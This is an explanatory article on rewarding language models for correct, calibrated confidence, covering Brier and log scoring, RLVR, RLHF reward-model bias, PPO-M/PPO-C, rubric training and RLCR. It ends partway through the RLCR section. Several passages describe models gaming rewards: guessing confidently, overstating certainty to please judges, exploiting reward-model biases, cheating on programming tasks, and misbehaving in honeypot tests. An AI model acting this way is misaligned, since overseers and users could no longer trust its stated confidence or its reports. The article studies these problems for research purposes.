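# Training language models with rewards for correct and calibrated decisions instead of human preferences

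## What a reward, a decision and a calibrated confidence are

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes one piece at a time by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing text. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, which is called post-training. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

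A reward can come from preferences: people, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers and pick the one they like better. It can also come from an outcome, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a predicted election result comes true. Outcomes make it possible to reward a model for how well its confidence fits its record, which a comparison of two answers doesn't measure directly. If a model writes "90 percent sure" on a thousand answers, anyone with the answer key can check whether about 900 of them are right. The methods for rewarding this rest on ideas older than language models, many of them from weather forecasting and statistics.

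### How a reward changes a model

The model in training goes by the name of *policy*: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from it. Training repeats a short loop. The algorithm takes a prompt, samples rollouts, obtains a reward for each, and then nudges the model's parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the nudge as a product of two factors:

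change in parameters ∝ (how good the output was) × (the direction that makes this output more likely)

A positive score for "how good" makes the output more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. The model learns only from its own outputs, not from correct answers it is given to copy, so an answer that never appears among the rollouts cannot be rewarded.

Lambert notes that in the usual setup for language models, the reward applies to the whole response rather than to each word. If a response contains a page of reasoning, an answer and "confidence: 80%", a single reward raises or lowers the probability of all three together.

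That number needs a yardstick, because a reward of 1 means little if every rollout gets 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, uses the other rollouts for the same prompt. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the score that enters the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. Take eight rollouts on one maths problem, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the algorithm pushes hard toward the rare successes and gently away from the common failures. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. How much the comparison is worth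 therefore depends on the size of the group and on how varied its rewards are, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.

### Feedback from outcomes and feedback from judges

This loop works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so the same algorithm will raise a measure of correctness or of charm. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, like the points in a game. Lambert describes training from human feedback as replacing that fixed reward with a learned model of what people prefer. This gives designers a lot of flexibility, but the learned reward is at best a proxy for what they want.

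A *decision* here is a commitment that can be checked against an outcome: an answer, a chosen option, a forecast, or a choice to abstain. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened. One rollout gives only the correct year, 1869. Another gives 1859, the year digging began, in a warm and well-organised paragraph. A judge who doesn't know the date may well pick the paragraph. Preference feedback records only that choice, so the training algorithm has no way to correct the judge's mistake. Decision feedback scores only whether the date is right, so the paragraph gets no reward.

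The most common decision reward is the one in the maths example. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if a verifier finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The line between the two kinds of feedback is a little less clean than the Suez example suggests, because somebody has to build the check, and it can be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on a set of factual questions and marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference string exactly, so a right answer worded unexpectedly could count as wrong. Reference answers also contain mistakes. These are faults in the check, and people can find and fix them by looking at the facts. But much of what people want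 from an assistant has no outcome to check. One of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a kind one may contain the same advice, and a preference captures the difference between them.

Even when the check is perfect, the 0-or-1 reward ignores how confident the model should be. Damani and colleagues observe that a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model had good reason to be sure of, and that "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5 percent chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", and the reward gives the model no reason to say that it is guessing.

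### Calibration, and how far it goes

Here, q is the confidence a model attaches to its decision, and p is the true chance that the decision is correct. The confidence may come from the probabilities inside the model, or the model may write it out in words or numbers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the written kind verbalized confidence, as in "I am 80% confident that..."

Once the model has written 1869, the answer is either right or wrong, with no chance involved. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute the uncertainty to the predictor, which has limited information and computation. In practice, the "true chance" p can be read as the frequency of correct answers among all those the model can't tell apart from this one.

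*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Of the decisions given 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should turn out correct, and the same should hold for every other confidence value. Nobody can check this on a single answer, and many answers may not be enough either. If a model states 0.048, 0.299, 0.460 and so on, never repeating a figure, the observed frequency at each figure is either 0 or 1. *Class 86*, a statistician's lecture notes, gives this example and the usual remedy, which is to sort the forecasts into buckets of similar confidence.

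The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap over such buckets:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bucket) × |accuracy in the bucket − mean confidence in the bucket|

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 on 60 answers and gets 42 right, then states 0.6 on another 40 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 0.7 on the first group and 0.6 on the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Damani and colleagues group answers into ten confidence buckets, but the number of buckets is a choice, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bucket can cancel each other out.

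People have this problem too. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only about half the time.

A forecaster can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Brier also works through an example of ten days, three of them rainy. Someone who forecast a 30 percent chance of rain on every day would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because all ten forecasts fall in one bucket where the stated confidence and the observed frequency are both 0.3. But the forecast is the same on wet and dry days, so nobody could use it to decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a language model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and writes "60 percent" after each answer has no calibration error, but its user can't tell which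 answers to double-check.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack *sharpness*, meaning that the stated probabilities don't concentrate near 0 and 1. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A training reward should encourage both calibration and sharpness, so ECE alone is a poor candidate.

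### Scores that reward honesty

Brier worried about something close to what machine-learning researchers now call reward hacking. Forecasters who knew how the Bureau would grade them could find it easier to work out how to score well than to predict the weather well, and he complained of "hedging" and "playing the system". He wanted a grade that gave them no reason to report anything but what they believed. He proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). This *Brier score* is negated when used as a training reward, so that higher is better.

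To see why it works, suppose an answer has a true chance p of being correct and the model states q. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Differentiating with respect to q gives

E′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest only at q = p. For example, if p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1.

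Multiplying out the brackets gives the same formula in a more telling shape:

E(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero for an honest forecaster, who is left with only the term p(1 − p). That term is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is one half, and zero when the outcome is certain. It is small for a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones, because the chances are then near 0 or 1. A forecaster who treats all days alike gets the full p(1 − p) for the average chance of rain. The Brier score therefore reflects how well a forecaster tells the days apart, which ECE misses. In Brier's ten-day example, a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, and the varying forecasts in his table score 0.19. (He adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the formula above.) The constant forecast of 0.3 also relies on hindsight,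 since nobody knows beforehand that it will rain on three days out of ten. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44.

Squaring the error is essential because the absolute error, the distance between q and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, a straight line in q with slope 1 − 2p, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is therefore 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. With p = 0.7, for example, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, also rewards exaggeration, though they grant its intuitive appeal. For a yes-or-no event, this score equals 1 minus the absolute error.

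A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a reward that depends on the stated probability and on what then happened. It is *proper* if no report has a higher expected reward than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the absolute error is improper. The zero-one score, which is 1 if the option with the highest stated probability comes about and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. If an option's true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.7, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Like the correctness reward in RLVR, the zero-one score rewards the right choice but gives no incentive to state an accurate confidence.

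One more strictly proper rule matters for training. The *logarithmic score* is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), with slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The expected rewards of the three rules for an answer with a true chance of 0.7 are as follows (with natural logarithms):

| Stated confidence | Brier | Absolute error | Logarithmic |
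|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The Brier and logarithmic columns both peak at 0.7, but the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6 at 99 percent confidence, 6.9 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at full certainty. Strict propriety determines which report is best, but not how large the penalty for each mistake should be. Choosing those penalties amounts to deciding which yes-or-no decisions the probabilities will be used for.

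Brier's score dates from 1950, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy in 1956 with a general description of the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes, and Savage in 1971 with making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery completed the description for general outcomes in the 2007 journal version of their report.

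The core of that description can be shown on a graph of an honest forecaster's expected reward against the true chance p. For the Brier score, the graph is the curve −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at both ends to −0.25 in the middle. If the forecaster instead reports 0.7 whatever the true chance is, the expected reward is a straight line that touches the curve at p = 0.7, where the report is honest. The rule is proper if all such lines stay on or below the curve, as lines that touch a convex (bowl-shaped) curve do. Every proper rule comes from a convex curve, and each new convex curve gives a new proper rule.

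The guarantee applies to the exact quantity that the forecaster is trying to raise, and rescaling that quantity can break it. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also depends on how the event turned out, so it can turn a proper score into an improper one.

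## Preference labels and written principles as sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training an assistant, takes its reward from people's comparisons of answers rather than from these scoring rules. A statement of confidence therefore affects the reward only if it changes which answer people pick. Constitutional training replaces some or all of those people with an AI judge that applies written principles. Both methods can reward qualities that no answer key covers, but they have trouble rewarding calibration, and the arithmetic of comparisons shows fairly precisely why.

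### From comparisons to a reward

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three stages of training on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. Then judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Judges can't read every rollout of a long training run, so the developers use the marked pairs to train a *reward model* that predicts the judges' preferences. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of next-word probabilities. In the third stage, the reward model scores the policy's rollouts and the usual training loop uses those scores as rewards, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO.

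The fitting step uses a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that judges pick A 50 percent of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the prediction is 88 percent. The developers adjust the reward model to make −log P(the choice the judge made) as small as possible on average. This is the logarithmic score from the previous section, applied to the judge's choice. Since the score is strictly proper, the best reward model is one whose predictions match how often judges choose each kind of answer. Its predictions are therefore calibrated to the judges' choices, but the formula does not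 include whether an answer is factually correct.

Suppose judges see many pairs of equally accurate answers, one assertive and one hedged, and pick the assertive one 60 percent of the time. The fitted gap d has to satisfy

1 / (1 + e^−d) = 0.6, so e^d = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and d = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The reward model gives assertive wording a bonus of 0.41. The bonus is the same for true and false answers if the judges favor the more assertive answer 60–40 both in pairs of true answers and in pairs of false ones.

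Training can turn a reward bonus of 0.41 for assertive wording into a much stronger bias. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with some weight β, for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the policy would multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescale. The odds of assertive over hedged wording would then grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, a model that started at even odds would end up assertive 60 percent of the time, the same rate at which the judges chose assertive wording. But Leng and colleagues start β at 0.05 for one of the models they train and at 0.01 for the other. At 0.05 the factor is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the model would almost never give the hedged version. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the figure shows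 only the direction in which training pushes the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of a similar effect with length, where RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew toward longer answers in the preference data.

Judges also care about accuracy. If they pick a correct answer over a wrong one 80 percent of the time, the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. A correct but hedged answer still beats a wrong but assertive one by 0.98 if the effects of accuracy and assertiveness add, and judges would pick it 73 percent of the time. So RLHF can make a model both more accurate and more assertive. But when the model can't answer a question, nearly all its rollouts are wrong and get the same accuracy term, so which ones training reinforces depends on their wording.

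### How reward models score stated confidence

The early evidence of overconfidence concerned the probabilities inside the model. Leng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the finding that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly because it sharpens their output probabilities, for example by moving a 60–40 split toward 100–0. Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues looked for prompts that would elicit calibrated written confidence from models trained with RLHF. Leng and colleagues adapted that prompt format and asked why the written numbers are overconfident.

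They began with two pairs of off-the-shelf models, each pair made up of one model before and after preference training. The models answered multiple-choice commonsense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and clustered near the top after it.

In their second experiment, Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models. They took answers from RewardBench, a public set of chosen and rejected answers, and made two copies of each that differed only in the confidence rating at the end. One copy had a random rating between 7 and 10, the other a rating between 0 and 3. For example, one answer explains how to clean and polish a car and ends with "Confidence: 2". Every reward model they tested tended to score the high-confidence copy higher, though some did so more strongly than others. The tendency weakened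 but persisted when they left out the prompt that explains the confidence scale.

Favouring the copy with the higher confidence rating is hardly a fault for the chosen answers, because a good answer may well deserve a high rating. The reward models also favoured the higher rating for the rejected answers, which is more telling. But "rejected" only means that another answer was preferred. A mediocre paragraph about car polish, for example, isn't false, and nobody can say what confidence rating it should have.

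*One Bias After Another* (2026) gets around this by testing reward models on answers that are known to be correct or incorrect, with uncertainty expressed in words. It sets out how an unbiased reward model should rank the four combinations:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and direct

The Brier score gives the same order. If a direct answer counts as 100 percent confidence and a hedged one as 60 percent, the scores are 0 for a direct correct answer, −0.16 for a hedged correct answer, −0.36 for a hedged wrong answer and −1 for a direct wrong answer. The reward models departed from this order. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. This is better evidence than the test with appended numbers because it involves real errors and ordinary hedging.

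The source of the bias is less certain. *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames human raters, arguing that they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. That is plausible, but the paper bases its argument on earlier work and not on a new measurement. Reward models also have biases beyond those of the people they imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on answers altered to show a particular bias, and found that the models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers far more than people did. All four were trained on versions of the same data collection, so the result may not hold for other reward models. Vagueness causes a different problem for calibration than assertiveness does, because a vague answer claims too little for anyone to score it.

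Reward models can also be biased toward hedging, and one that always favoured it would be as uninformative about calibration as one that never did. *BiasReducer* (2026), which evaluates reward models on several kinds of bias, treats preferring assertive language and reacting to cautious language as separate faults, both defined as independent of the answer's quality.

### Repairs that keep the judges' labels

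Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. Neither needs an answer key, so developers can use both on open-ended requests as well as quiz questions.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Each pair of answers in its training data becomes four items, as each answer appears once with a high confidence rating and once with a low one. Further training teaches the reward model to score the chosen answer higher with the high rating and the rejected answer higher with the low rating. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. In the maths data, a narrow preference often meant that both answers reached the same solution by different routes, and training on such pairs would teach the model to doubt a correct solution just because the other answer was preferred.

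The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores the remaining text, and calculates

r = r̂ + w (r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the text without the rating, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is a weight set to 2. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and gains 0.8 at 0.1.

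This rewards confidence in answers that the reward model scores above average and doubt about those it scores below average. But the formula is linear in s, which pushes reports to the extremes, as the previous section showed. The policy does best by reporting 1 when it expects an above-average score and 0 when it expects a below-average one. No setting of the adjustment makes an honest 0.7 the best report.

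The table gives Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, a small open model, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. "Start" is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Accuracy, start → PPO | ECE, start | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
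| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but in the table, expected calibration error (ECE) falls on four of the six tests for Llama3-8B. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, ECE rises on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time.

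The rise in accuracy explains most of the fall in ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bucket, ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the mean confidence. On that assumption, the mean confidence of Llama3-8B rose slightly with PPO on all six tests, for example from 0.87 to 0.89 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose more, which narrowed the gap between the two. This is consistent with a reward that favors both accuracy and assertiveness.

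Both repairs lower ECE on every row, but ECE doesn't show whether a user can tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues also report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which does. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so at 0.5 the ratings are useless for this purpose. For Llama3-8B with either repair, the AUC lies between 0.49 and 0.61 on all six tests, about the same as before, so the ratings came down without becoming much more informative. On TruthfulQA, ordinary PPO made a rating of 10 especially likely, and PPO-M made a rating of 9 especially likely. On school maths, the model got only about one answer in ten right, and an ECE of 0.80 means that its stated confidence was still close to certainty.

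The repair had a larger effect in a version for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Adding the confidence comparisons to an existing DPO version of Mistral-7B cut ECE from 0.29 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA and from 0.18 to 0.05 on CommonsenseQA. It also raised the AUC on all six tests, to 0.72 on the science exams. Part of the gain came from the additional data, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs also lowered ECE on TruthfulQA, to 0.21. The rest of the gain suggests that comparisons can carry some information about when to be confident.

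The repairs had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded for quality, the Llama model scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Raising the weight w in PPO-C lowered both ECE and the MT-Bench score, but the trade-off was mild over the range that Leng and colleagues tried.

*One Bias After Another* reduces the effect of hedging on a reward model's score by using a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers. All the reward models tested then showed less bias against uncertainty. They also favoured hedging more in general, but the size of the shift depended on how uncertain the reward model itself was about the question. This dependence is encouraging, because a uniform shift towards hedging would only have replaced one bias with another.

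*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a reason to be careful with all such fixes that target a single bias. Reward models rely on several features that go together with quality in the preference data, such as length and agreement with the user's beliefs. If a developer removes the bonus for one of them, training still reinforces whatever raises the score, so the model may come to exploit the others more. A model that is no longer rewarded for sounding sure could still be rewarded for agreeing with the user. Leng and colleagues' MT-Bench scores can't rule this out, because a grader with the same biases would not penalize it.

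### Written principles and rubrics

The judges' tastes are implicit in RLHF. Nobody writes down that assertive answers deserve a bonus of 0.41, and a developer who wants to change the bonus has to collect new comparisons or alter the reward model. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes the standard explicit in a list of written principles. The model first uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and learns from the revisions. Then an AI judge compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices are the preferences used for reinforcement learning.

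A principle can cover uncertainty directly, for instance by favoring the answer that is more honest about its uncertainty. The reward model still converts the AI judge's preference rates into rewards in the same way. If the judge picks the hedged answer in 70 percent of pairs, whether or not the hedge is warranted, the reward model gives hedging a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The principle has then reversed the bias against hedging without tying the reward to the facts. To do better, the judge has to distinguish warranted hedges from unwarranted ones. A judge with much the same knowledge as the policy can detect a claim which that knowledge gives reason to doubt, but it can't detect an error that both make.

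Anthropic now uses its constitution to shape the text its models learn from as well as their feedback. Unlike a score, a document can include an explanation of the reasons behind a principle. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its alignment training was still ordinary RLHF on chats. Its *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, describes training Claude models on documents in line with the constitution, on conversations that demonstrate constitutional answers to hard questions, and on a varied set of environments. According to Anthropic, all of these reduced how often Claude misbehaved in honeypot tests, which are staged situations that offer a model a chance to do something it shouldn't. Honeypot tests measure conduct, though, so a model could pass them all while stating 90 percent confidence in answers that are right half the time.

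OpenAI has taken a different route to rewarding character. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) list traits they want to encourage, including truthfulness, openness to correction and epistemic humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge). The accompanying paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues breaks these down into fifteen traits. None is called "epistemic humility", but two express much of the same idea. Truthfulness means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and *metacognitive transparency* means making assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections visible enough for a person to inspect.

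The reward comes from rubrics. A language model writes a realistic conversation around one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health or law, along with a rubric that lists what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease and asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the rubric, a good answer should retract the unverifiable claim, invent no citations, give a calibrated summary of the evidence, and offer only claims the user can check. A rubric like this is much more specific than "which answer is better?", and it would penalise the assertive answer that a hurried judge might choose.

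Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models with the same amount of computation. One received the company's standard reinforcement-learning data, and the other received the same data with 5 percent replaced by conversations of this kind. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. A control run shows that the reward caused the improvement. When the same conversations were used with a reward for general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas the trait rewards improved seven of the ten.

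Some of the improvement could have come from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't explain most of the effect.

The score for metacognitive transparency rose from 0.32 to 0.47, which means that answers expressed uncertainty more often or more clearly. The paper reports no calibration error, so the published results don't show whether the stated uncertainty matched the error rate. Across 13 OpenAI models, the ranking by metacognitive transparency agreed closely with the ranking on an internal test of factual accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). This hints that transparency and calibration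 are related, but newer models tend to be better at most things, and a model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...*, a technology news article, contrasts the two companies' methods and notes that nobody has compared them directly. The methods are more alike than they look, because both companies write down what they value and then depend on someone or something to recognise it in an answer.

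### Requests without an answer key

The best argument for judges is that much of an assistant's work has no outcome to check. In one of OpenAI's test conversations, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, asks only for calming film recommendations. The baseline model recommends films, while the model with trait training warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist before it suggests films. Most people would say the second answer is better, and a judge can reward it. An answer key wouldn't help, because the question was about films and both lists are fine.

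Judges can also reward the manner of an answer, as with the panicking speaker in the previous section. But preferring plain statements isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level is better off without three qualifications, and judges who prefer the direct answer give developers accurate information about what readers need.

The effects of this kind of feedback can also extend beyond the cases the judges saw. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the trait conversations to health. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks. A correctness reward, by contrast, needs a new set of checkable questions for each field, and some fields have none. It also isn't a safe default, because a plain 0-or-1 reward for correct answers produces its own overconfidence.

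Judges can't settle which values to reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their list of traits as a starting point for research and leave the wider question to public deliberation.

### What a judge can see in one answer

Another of OpenAI's examples shows a limit of judging replies. A user gets itchy, watery eyes every spring and wants a definite diagnosis. The baseline model replies that it is classic hay fever. The model with trait training replies that the pattern "most strongly fits" seasonal allergies and that it can't be certain online. A grader with a rubric about uncertainty will prefer the second reply. But if 98 of every 100 people who write this message have hay fever, the first reply is barely overconfident, and the second may leave the user with more doubt than the facts warrant. The grader can't tell which reply is better calibrated from the conversation alone, because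 it doesn't include that frequency.

A judge reading a single answer can see whether the model stated its confidence, whether it contradicted itself by saying both "I'm certain" and "roughly 60 percent", and whether it drew a firm conclusion from evidence it described as weak. A judge who knows the subject can also see whether the answer is right. But one answer doesn't show whether a stated confidence of 70 percent was correct. A right answer given with 70 percent confidence could come from a calibrated model whose true chance of being right was 0.7, or from an underconfident model whose true chance was 0.99.

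A judge who only picks winners can reward overconfidence even with perfect knowledge of the facts. Suppose a model gives a large set of answers that it can't tell apart, and 70 percent of them are right. Each answer comes in two versions, one stating a confidence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. The judge prefers the 0.9 version when the answer is right and the 0.7 version when it is wrong, so the 0.9 version wins 70 percent of the comparisons. A reward model that also can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones will give the 0.9 version a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. By the same reasoning, 1.0 beats 0.9, so training pushes the model toward claiming certainty. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M comparisons have this structure, with "chosen" and "rejected" in place of right and wrong.

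The Brier score favors stating 0.7 over 0.9, the opposite of the comparison's result. Stating 0.9 improves the score by 0.08 when the answer is right and worsens it by 0.32 when the answer is wrong. Since the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average change is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04. The comparison recorded which version was better each time but not by how much, so it left out the size of the less frequent, larger losses that discourage a model from overstating its confidence. A grader who has the answer key can keep those amounts by awarding the Brier score itself instead of picking a winner.

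## Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), Damani and colleagues give the model the usual reward for a correct answer and add the Brier score of the confidence it states. The two terms need careful balancing. If the Brier term counts for too much, the model can earn the most reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

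### Why a 0-or-1 reward leads to guessing

RLCR builds on RLVR, whose 0-or-1 reward gives a model no incentive to signal uncertainty. Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that the model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure". *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, cites evidence that refusal rates often fall sharply after RLVR.

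RLVR's reward is the same whatever confidence q the model states, but this doesn't explain why confidence rises during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems with a 0-or-1 reward, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

A likely reason is that a model becomes more accurate by moving probability away from wrong outputs, and the reward gives it no incentive to keep the remaining probability spread out. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training on expected reward can leave a policy with most of its probability on a single output. The reward doesn't require this, since a policy that divides its probability among several correct rollouts earns just as much. But a model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one output for the training questions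 may do the same for unfamiliar ones, where it is more often wrong.

Whether calibration gets worse depends on the measure. When Ma and colleagues read confidence from the model's output probabilities, training lowered average ECE across five maths tests from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose by 11 points. But a measure that counts only the buckets in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

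### The output format and the reward

An RLCR rollout has four parts in a fixed order: the reasoning, a short answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Under the longer version of the prompt, the analysis should name specific weaknesses, such as an ambiguity in the question or another approach that would lead to a different answer, but should not suggest repairs. The model may also write that it can find no further problems. A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four parts.

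Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

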